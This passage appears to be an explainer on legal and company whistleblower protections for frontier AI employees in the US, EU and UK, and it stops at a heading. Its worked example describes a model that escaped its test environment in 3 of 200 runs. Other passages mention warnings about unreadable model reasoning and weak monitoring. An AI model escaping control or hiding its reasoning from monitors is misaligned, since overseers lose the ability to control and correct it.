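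Nora would be better protected in California if the company's public report claimed that the model had never escaped, because she could then reasonably suspect a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 and section 1102.5 would both protect her if she told her manager or the attorney general, and she would not have to prove that a catastrophe was possible. She would still have no protection under either law if she told METR or a newspaper.

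Nora would usually be safest emailing her manager first and then going to the attorney general if the company did nothing, because that order also satisfies New York's rule.

### California's November recommendations

California may soon widen SB 53. On 16 November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that Newsom had ordered in September. It proposes extending the law's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would restore the protection for contractors that the bill had included in July 2025.

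The report also recommends that companies report more kinds of safety incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours. This would help whistleblowers indirectly, because an employee who knew the company had concealed an escape could report a breach of law instead of having to prove a catastrophic danger. But the whistleblower proposal, as CalMatters describes it, would still leave out current employees who have no safety duties.

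According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations are not binding, so they need new legislation to take effect. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, but CalMatters does not quote him on whistleblowers.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

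Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress intervenes.

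The Great American AI Act threatens state AI laws with a three-year freeze. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes another threat, a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. He says the bill would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents, and would undo most of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

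Such a bill could weaken SB 53's whistleblower protections even if it left them in force. If California could no longer require companies to publish a framework and follow it, employees could no longer report a company's failure to follow its framework as a violation of the act. They would have to rely on the catastrophic-risk provision, which is much harder to satisfy. Section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act are probably safer, because they protect workers in every industry and Congress would be less likely to treat them as AI laws.

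## What protection do employees have in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

AI company employees in Dublin or London generally have stronger legal protection than those in San Francisco. EU law makes an employer justify any harm an employee suffers after making a protected report, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. British law protects reports that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. But both do little for staff in California, even when their company sells its models in Europe.

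### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, required EU countries to pass national laws that meet a common minimum by December 2021. An employee in Dublin therefore relies on Irish law, which may give more protection than the directive requires but not less.

The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and suppliers' staff. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Colleagues and relatives are protected too if they could face retaliation for someone else's report. The directive would cover a freelance tester, whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

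The report must concern a breach of EU law in an area the directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection. Lawful conduct can also count as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule. The breach need not have happened yet, as long as it is very likely to. People who report need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it, so they are still protected if they make an honest and reasonable mistake about either.

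Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person who made it what they are doing about it within a further three months. Employees may also go straight to a national authority, whereas New York usually requires them to tell the company first. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected.

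The directive protects people who go public in any of these situations:

- They reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They reasonably believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy evidence or the authority is involved in the breach.

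An employee might rely on the danger of irreversible damage if a company were about to publish a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. The employee would still need reasonable grounds to think that publication would breach EU law.

Only the staff who handle a report may learn who made it, unless the reporter consents or an official investigation or court case requires disclosure. Reporters may reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose the breach. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. This rule is clearer than American law on copying documents, under which a court may weigh half a dozen factors afterwards. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot use an arbitration clause to limit them.

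The directive also reverses the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. If the three researchers OpenAI fired had worked in Dublin, the company might have had to prove in court what they did wrong, but only after they showed that their warnings about unreadable reasoning concerned a breach of EU law.

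### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the act a few weeks earlier, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to Article 87 or its start date.

The amendments postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, staff have fewer breaches to report. The delay matters less at frontier developers because the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

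Before August 2026, the directive did not protect staff from retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A report that also revealed a breach of data protection law, for example, could already have qualified for protection.

The AI Act makes it easier to report some dangerous practices that would be lawful in the United States. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health and safety. In Bullock and Arnold's example of the failed cyberattack test, an employee in the EU could report the weak safeguards as a breach of Article 55. The employee would need only reasonable grounds to believe the safeguards were inadequate, even if the company disagreed.

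Warnings raised earlier in a model's development are harder to tie to a breach of the act, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is unsettled how much of development the duty to assess systemic risks covers. An employee who reported a plan to make future models' reasoning unreadable could therefore struggle to identify a breach. Nora, the tester whose model escaped in 3 of 200 runs, would have a better case if she worked in Dublin. Because the release is two weeks away, she could report that a breach was very likely unless the company improved its safeguards.

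### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and only the Commission can enforce the rules on them, so the AI Office is usually a more useful recipient for reports than a national authority. The directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities.

The office launched an online reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it to report in any official EU language. They can attach documents, and a secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer the office's questions, all anonymously. Pingen says the tool uses certified encryption, which the Commission's page does not mention.

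The tool can't hide clues to the employee's identity in the report, such as an attached document that the company could trace through its access logs. An employee could also choose the wrong form. The office's separate channel for complaints from the general public, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires a name and contact details.

The Commission has strong powers to act on a report. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the act, it can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and ask for access to its source code. It can then ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But a whistleblower cannot make the Commission use any of these powers, and may have to wait up to six months for a reply, the longest deadline Pingen lists. A frontier developer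 may have released another model by then.

The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool or what came of their reports. Even a yearly count, like the one California's attorney general must begin publishing in 2027, would help employees judge whether to trust it.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act, the main employment statute in England, Scotland and Wales. The protection applies from a worker's first day. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the report serves the public interest and reveals a type of wrongdoing listed in the statute. These types include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, environmental damage, and danger to anyone's health or safety.

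The health and safety category does not require a broken law or a minimum number of deaths. Unlike the laws of New York and Illinois, it also does not require the danger to be "substantial and specific". The main difficulty for AI employees is that the wrongdoing or danger must have happened, be happening or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not, so a consultant's warning that a company's redundancy plans could breach employment law was not enough.

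On a strict reading, that could exclude an employee who thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The employee could reply that the statute's test is whether someone is likely to be *endangered*, not harmed, and that a 2% risk of death is already a danger. This reading seems more natural, since nobody would call a building with a 2% chance of collapsing safe. No tribunal appears to have applied either reading to an AI model.

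Even if a British employee proves that she made a protected disclosure, her dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it, according to Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). A tester fired mainly for using an unapproved app and partly for her warnings could therefore lose a claim of automatic unfair dismissal. Sarbanes-Oxley's contributing-factor test would be easier for her to meet.

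According to Paterson in *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a 2025 government-commissioned review found that about 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed at a tribunal and that claimants' legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. As with the American figures, settlements may mean that the success rate understates employees' real prospects.

### Regulators and journalists under British law

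Employees can report to their employer or go directly to a "prescribed person", which is a regulator or other body on an official government list. When reporting to one of these bodies, they must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true.

This system covers frontier AI poorly. In *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, Harris, Morris and colleagues describe their review for the government, which drew on evidence from 2023 and found no prescribed person specifically for the technology sector. An employee could tell the Information Commissioner about misuse of personal data, but would have no obvious regulator to tell about a model that can plan cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government, but it is a research body rather than a regulator. Ministers amended the list again in April 2026,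 according to the UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026), so an employee should check the current version before reporting.

British law can also protect disclosures to a journalist, or to an evaluator such as METR. Besides believing the information substantially true and not acting for personal gain, the employee must usually meet one of three conditions:

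- They reasonably believe the employer will punish them if they report to it or to a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the matter, and they reasonably believe that someone will conceal or destroy evidence if they tell the employer.
- They have already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem is, whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidence to someone else, and what the employer did about any earlier report. A separate rule drops the three conditions when the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious", as it could be if a model were capable of causing mass casualties. Even then, an employee who gave a newspaper unnecessary technical details would struggle to show that the disclosure was reasonable.

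A company can make disclosure to an evaluator much safer by authorising staff, in its own reporting procedure, to take concerns to an outside organisation. The law then treats such a report as one made to the employer, with none of these extra conditions. The act also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

### British reforms in 2025 and 2026

The Employment Rights Act 2025 expressly added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing from April 2026, but it added nothing about AI. In October 2026, the government opened a wider consultation on whether the list adequately covers AI's risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026).

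The health and safety category already covers many such risks. A new category would help most where the danger to people is indirect, for example when a company guards a model's weights so poorly that a foreign government could steal them. An employee who reported this today might have to identify a legal obligation that the company was breaching.

The government is also considering whether to drop the "substantially true" requirement for reports to prescribed persons. Dropping it would help an employee who has seen one alarming test but not the company's full results, though it would do little without a prescribed person who understands frontier models.

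Private employers with 50 or more staff might also have to maintain a whistleblowing procedure and follow up on reports. Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) notes that this would bring Britain closer to the EU, but that most large and medium-sized businesses already have such procedures. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and the government is expected to respond later that year, according to Littler's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

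In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed whistleblower protection among ten gaps in how the UK handles AI safety.

### An employee in San Francisco

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that her company is hiding a serious safety problem from the AI Office. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so she has a breach to report. The Commission's page does not limit the whistleblower tool to people in Europe, and the AI Office could investigate her report like any other.

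Protecting her from dismissal is much harder. The directive requires EU countries to pass laws, but none of its articles specifies whether those laws must protect someone working outside the EU. European rules on employment contracts generally favour the law of the country where the employee usually works, and a California court would have little reason to apply Irish law to a dismissal in San Francisco.

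California law may not protect her either. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the people who may receive a protected report, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers breaches of federal, state and local law, not EU law. Federal trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to American officials and lawyers. If she sent the AI Office a confidential document, her employer could sue her in California, and the directive's protection for trade secrets might not help her there. Her main protection would be anonymity. She could reduce the risk by describing the problem without attaching documents, and by separately reporting any breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general.

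The law is less clear for employees working outside the EU. An employee of the Dublin office on a six-month assignment in San Francisco could probably still rely on Irish law, because a temporary posting doesn't normally change where someone usually works. A permanent remote worker in California whose contract is with an Irish subsidiary would have a weaker argument. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided either question. National laws may also differ, and some countries may be late in applying the directive to AI Act breaches, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which publishes guides to the act.

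British government guidance, *Whistleblowing*, describes the law as protecting workers in Great Britain. Unfair dismissal claims have a similar limit, but in *Lawson v Serco* (2006) the country's highest court accepted exceptions, such as for someone a British employer posts abroad to work for its British business. A Google DeepMind researcher sent abroad from London might qualify, but an engineer OpenAI hired in San Francisco almost certainly would not.

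The British act, however, covers reports by staff in London about wrongdoing anywhere in the world, whichever country's law governs it. It would protect a researcher in OpenAI's London office who told her manager that colleagues in San Francisco were breaching the EU's AI Act. If she told the AI Office instead, she would probably have to meet the same conditions as for a disclosure to the press.

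Britain may soon pay whistleblowers in other countries. The consultation proposes that the Serious Fraud Office reward people who report economic crime, and HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) notes that they could qualify from any country. An engineer in San Francisco might earn a reward for reporting that her company had defrauded British investors by lying about a model's safety, but she would get nothing for warning only that the model was dangerous.

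## How do the companies' own reporting channels work?

OpenAI appears to be the only frontier developer that has published a general whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has published a narrower one covering reports that the company has broken its own safety commitments, and most of their competitors say they have a policy but keep it largely private. An OpenAI employee who reports fraud should get an investigation and an update within 30 days, but one who reports a dangerous model gets a review with no deadline, which can end once the company is satisfied that the right people made the decision.

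### OpenAI's first policy, October 2024

OpenAI first published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The text, from OpenAI (2024), is marked "v.10.2024", and Transformer also dates its publication to October. Some accounts say April, and one AIWI case study gives both dates, but April was when OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, its anonymous hotline, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI already had a policy before October. ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands* describes the company publicly citing one that summer, when outsiders could not yet read it.

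Under the three-page 2024 policy, staff could report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline, and some kinds of complaint went to the board's Audit Committee. Complaints about "business or policy choices", including product launches, went to the teams responsible for those choices, so an employee who thought a launch was too dangerous could end up complaining to the people launching the product.

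### The January 2026 revision

OpenAI replaced this text with a 13-page policy on 12 January 2026. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that it at least partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so it is unclear how much they influenced the new policy.

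The new policy gives safety concerns their own category and sets deadlines for handling misconduct. It also moves coordination of reports from the legal team towards a compliance team. AIWI had objected to the legal team's role because company lawyers must serve the company's interests, which may conflict with the whistleblower's.

OpenAI's 2024 policy banned staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. In its 2026 policy, the company promises to respect anonymity but doesn't repeat that ban.

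### Misconduct and safety concerns

OpenAI's current policy (2026) defines misconduct as breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to an investigation team, which gathers documents and interviews people. The investigators discuss their findings with human resources and agree on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

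An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI would like staff to raise these in ordinary discussions first, but they can go to the compliance team or the hotline at any time. The compliance team then consults experts and does one of two things:

- It concludes that the appropriate people have made the decision, or are making it.
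- It escalates the concern to senior leaders, to an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It is meant to check that the right people have enough information, so a reviewer who finds that they do could close the case without deciding whether the model was safe.

A company could reasonably treat the two kinds of report differently, because two honest teams may disagree about whether a 2% risk is acceptable, and an investigator trained to find fraud could not settle the question. But this doesn't explain why safety concerns have no deadline, since they may be more urgent than a false expense claim.

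An employee may sometimes be able to choose the faster process. OpenAI classifies failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern. But it classifies any breach of law as misconduct, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. An employee who reported a breach of the framework could therefore argue that it was also misconduct and that the deadlines for misconduct reports applied.

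OpenAI's examples of misconduct also include "using non-approved communication channels" and disclosing confidential information to third parties without authorisation. OpenAI therefore had a written rule against unapproved channels more than eight months before it fired the three safety researchers. This only partly supports its claim that its policies were clear, because the document does not identify the approved apps or show whether managers enforced the rule.

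### Anthropic's policy on its own commitments

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's commitments on testing and safeguarding its most powerful models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that it had not published.

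At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about that officer go to the company's president. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, which sells whistleblowing systems. AIWI thinks research partners and outside evaluators can probably use the channel too.

Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI says no other frontier developer had publicly made such a commitment. The commitment does not require Anthropic to publish the results of the reviews.

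Because the channel covers only breaches of one document, Anthropic can narrow what employees can report by rewriting that document. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises the company for weakening its commitment to pause development in version 3.0 of the document. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause may now find it harder to identify a breach.

The table compares the two companies' published channels. In the Anthropic column, the entry on outside reports comes from the company's answers about its wider whistleblowing policy in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). The other entries in that column come from AIWI's review.

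| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concerns | Anthropic: breaches of its scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else providing services | The same | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and evaluators |
| Who receives the report | A manager, compliance, human resources, legal, security investigators or the hotline | Colleagues and managers in normal discussion, compliance or the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
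| Anonymity | Yes, and the company can reply through the hotline | The same | Yes, through NAVEX |
| Board access | The company may notify the Audit Committee | The company may escalate to the Safety and Security Committee | AIWI mentions none |
| Deadlines | Two business days to acknowledge, 30 days for an update | None | AIWI mentions none |
| Appeal | None | None | AIWI mentions none |
| Retaliation | Forbidden if the report was in good faith | The same | Forbidden |
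| Reports to outside authorities | Allowed without telling OpenAI first | The same | Anthropic says it protects them |

OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers subtle treatment, such as isolating someone, as well as dismissal. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so the company and a critic could still dispute whether a bad review was retaliation. AIWI warns that a company policy does not usually give employees rights they can enforce in court, especially when their contract lets the company dismiss them at will. If no statute protects the report, an employee fired for making it may be unable to sue the company for breaking its own policy.

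Former staff are covered only in the EU, where the directive requires it. OpenAI also asks contractors to raise a concern with their own employer first if it does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft

As of December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published either none or only fragments of their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that July, xAI said it had a private policy that applied only to its own employees. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an improvement.

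Google, Meta and Microsoft publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. Because they are listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires them to let employees send anonymous complaints about accounting to the board's audit committee. The act does not require a similar channel for employees who think a model is dangerous.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Google, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have signed the part of the code that contains this policy example, but signing did not oblige them to publish one because it is only an example.

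The institute's July 2026 index is the most recent outside grading. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in several areas, including governance and accountability. Three of the four indicators in the governance area concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company discloses, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's legal structure.

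| Company | Published policy at the start of 2026, according to AIWI | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its scaling policy | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | No, or only fragments | C- |
| Meta | No, or only fragments | D+ |
| xAI | No, or only fragments | F |
| Mistral | No, or only fragments | F |

Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Z.ai got an F. The institute recommended that all three establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. It did not grade Microsoft.

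These grades don't reliably reflect what a policy says. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI even though OpenAI has published much more, and reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the institute thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the October firings.

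### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 people and organisations signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. OpenAI was then the only company that had published its policy, according to an AIWI press release (2025).

On *AI Companies*, its campaign's main page, AIWI asks for two levels of information. Level 1 is the policy itself, including who investigates, how long they have and whether the whistleblower can appeal. Level 2 is evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously, and how many people left the company after reporting. None of the six companies AIWI had rated published Level 2 evidence at the time of the ratings.

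AIWI argues that publishing a reporting procedure doesn't hurt a company competitively, because the procedure contains no trade secrets. It points to companies in other industries that already publish theirs, including Heineken, Tata Steel and the chip-equipment maker ASML. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases. A company might still understandably hesitate, because a published promise is easier to quote against it in court or in the press, but this also makes publication useful to employees.

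One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer about the letter but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. He said AIWI had offered the company help before and after the campaign began. The Information also reported the letter. Nobody appears to have made the letter public, so it is unclear what the company objected to. Transformer reports that AIWI asked the company's employees about support for internal channels, and the company may have disliked that contact more than AIWI's request to publish.

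The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

### A complaint about top management

An OpenAI employee who believes that the chief executive has misled the board about a model's safety can report this as misconduct, and the company should check that the investigators have no conflict of interest. But the investigators must then agree on the outcome with an "appropriate manager", and the policy does not name anyone senior enough to fill that role when the complaint is about the chief executive. AIWI criticises OpenAI for not setting out a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

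OpenAI may tell its Audit Committee about a serious allegation, but the employee who reported it cannot insist on this. SB 53 should help if she uses the anonymous channel it requires, because the company must share those reports with its directors and withhold them from any officer accused in them. OpenAI may do this in practice even though its policy doesn't mention it.

The compliance team might escalate a safety complaint, such as one about a rushed release, to the Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override that group. The board's Safety and Security Committee would be a better check on the chief executive, but the compliance team and the experts it consults decide whether the complaint reaches the committee.

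At Anthropic, both named recipients are founders: Kaplan and the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. AIWI mentions no separate route for a report about him. An employee could reasonably hesitate to make such a report, though nothing suggests that either recipient would bury it. A direct address for an independent director would solve much of this problem at both companies.

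### A danger that breaks no rule

Nora, the tester whose model escaped in 3 of 200 runs, has no breach to report, because her company followed its safety framework and described the result honestly. If she worked at Anthropic, the published policy would not cover her concern, but she could still raise it with her manager or through Anthropic's other channels. Anthropic's transparency page lists three ways to report safety concerns, according to the Future of Life Institute.

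OpenAI's policy would clearly cover her. The company's examples of safety concerns include insufficient safeguards and "emerging risk from new model capabilities". They also include weaknesses in monitoring, so the policy would cover the three researchers' warnings about unreadable reasoning too. OpenAI promised not to retaliate against anyone for raising such a concern in good faith, and it says it fired the three researchers for something else.

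But Nora's model is due for release in two weeks. OpenAI has set no deadline for the review and does not promise to delay a release until the review ends. The compliance team could also find that senior staff knew about the escapes and accepted the risk. Nora could not appeal that finding, although she could go to California's attorney general.

OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made "with good intent" and with sound reasoning and debate. If it was, OpenAI says, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for most arguments at work, but well-meaning people can still make a dangerous decision after a proper debate.

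### A reporter whom colleagues can identify

OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that would show who submitted an anonymous report. This protects the sender well when hundreds of people could have written the report. But if it describes test results that only five people saw, their manager can probably guess who wrote it, especially if one of them had already complained about the results in a meeting.

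The compliance team may also have to ask people who know the model whether the escapes are serious, and some of them may recognise Nora's argument or even her phrasing. OpenAI limits the details to people with a "need to know", but in a small team those could be the people she most wants to avoid.

OpenAI's staff in the EU have better protection because their terms include the EU whistleblower directive's rule on keeping a reporter's identity confidential. OpenAI could easily make the same promise everywhere. It could also restore its 2024 ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters, which would be most useful in this situation.

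For certain kinds of report, including complaints of retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated. It does not promise this to people who raise safety concerns. If Nora's manager guessed that she had made the report and began leaving her out of meetings, Nora would have to report that herself.

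She can lower the risk by leaving out details that only she knows, or by waiting until more people have seen the results. But a vaguer report is harder to investigate, and waiting leaves little time before the release. It may be safer to report openly by email, which at least creates a dated record.

### What insiders think of the channels

There is no good public estimate of how many AI employees trust these systems. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and says a large share did not know about or understand their company's system, but it does not give the number of people or the percentage. One insider told AIWI it "feels uncomfortable" to ask about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider claimed that managers were automatically told when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

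AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions cover what concerns employees have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI does not appear to have published the results yet.

Frightened employees will only answer the survey if it is anonymous, but anonymity makes it hard to confirm that they work where they claim to. AIWI plans to recruit through trusted routes, include questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and remove suspicious responses. It also says both that it collects no metadata and that it monitors "metadata on survey completion", which could worry a cautious respondent. Even if every respondent were verified, the survey would overrepresent people with strong feelings about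 whistleblowing, because respondents choose whether to take part. The results will probably be more useful for understanding why people stay silent than for estimating how many do.

AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through the press. They may have distrusted the internal channels, or tried them first without success.

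### The risk of reporting internally

According to AIWI, about 75% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company. AIWI also says that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers.

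The figures suggest that internal reporting is riskier, but it is hard to say by how much because they describe different groups. Most people who suffer retaliation never receive an award. If both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom suffered retaliation, then 19 of the 75 who reported internally would have suffered it (about 25%), compared with one of the 25 who went straight to the SEC (4%). Internal reporting would then look about six times as dangerous.

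Part of the difference arises because a company cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Going straight to a regulator may keep the employee safer but leave the problem unfixed for longer. Employees in New York who do this can also lose legal protection.

### Why many reports can be a good sign

The best-known evidence on internal hotlines comes from a 2020 study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic now uses. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits.

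The number of reports depends both on how many problems there are and on how willing staff are to report them, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean few problems. Suppose two companies each have 50 serious problems. At the first, employees report 60% of them, so managers receive 30 reports and remain unaware of 20 problems. At the second, employees are afraid and report only 10%, so managers receive 5 reports and remain unaware of 45 problems. The second company has fewer hotline reports but is more likely to end up in court.

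The study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break the law less often. In that case, adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. The finding may also apply only partly to AI safety. Fines and lawsuits are a reasonable measure of fraud or harassment, but a dangerous model may cause neither until someone gets hurt. A hotline can also help only if the person who receives a report understands it and has the power to act on it.

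AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Of those that had lost money to misconduct, a third said their reporting channels had helped them uncover more than 80% of the losses. EQS sells whistleblowing software, so it has a commercial interest in that result, and companies can only estimate losses they know about.

The same reasoning applies to any statistics that AI companies publish. If reports at OpenAI fell in 2027, the company might have fewer problems, or its staff might be more afraid to report them after the October firings. A rise in the share of anonymous reports, or in the number of employees who left after making a report, would suggest that staff were more afraid.

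## What may staff tell outside evaluators, lawyers and journalists?

Anthropic lets its staff discuss most safety matters with METR's researchers, while OpenAI chooses in advance which employees may talk freely to some of its outside assessors. Neither arrangement gives an employee a legal right to speak. Employees can usually tell a lawyer more than they can tell an evaluator, and American law protects them least when they talk to a journalist.

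### Why evaluators are an ambiguous audience

The company agrees to share only particular information with external evaluators, sometimes through particular people. Employees may still come to think of the evaluators as colleagues, because they sometimes work in the company's offices. An employee who tells them more than the company agreed to share, or uses an unapproved app to talk to them, may break the same rules as someone who leaks to a competitor. Korbak's job was to work with METR, but OpenAI still objected to the channels he used.

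Staff at METR, an outside evaluator, refer to each unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is (METR, 2026). This makes it less likely that information from an AI company's employee will spread further, but it doesn't authorise the employee to share it.

Evaluators may also be unable to act on what staff tell them. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood worried that a harsh report on the Hugging Face attack might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They said this risk influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, though they stood by its findings.

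### METR's access at Anthropic

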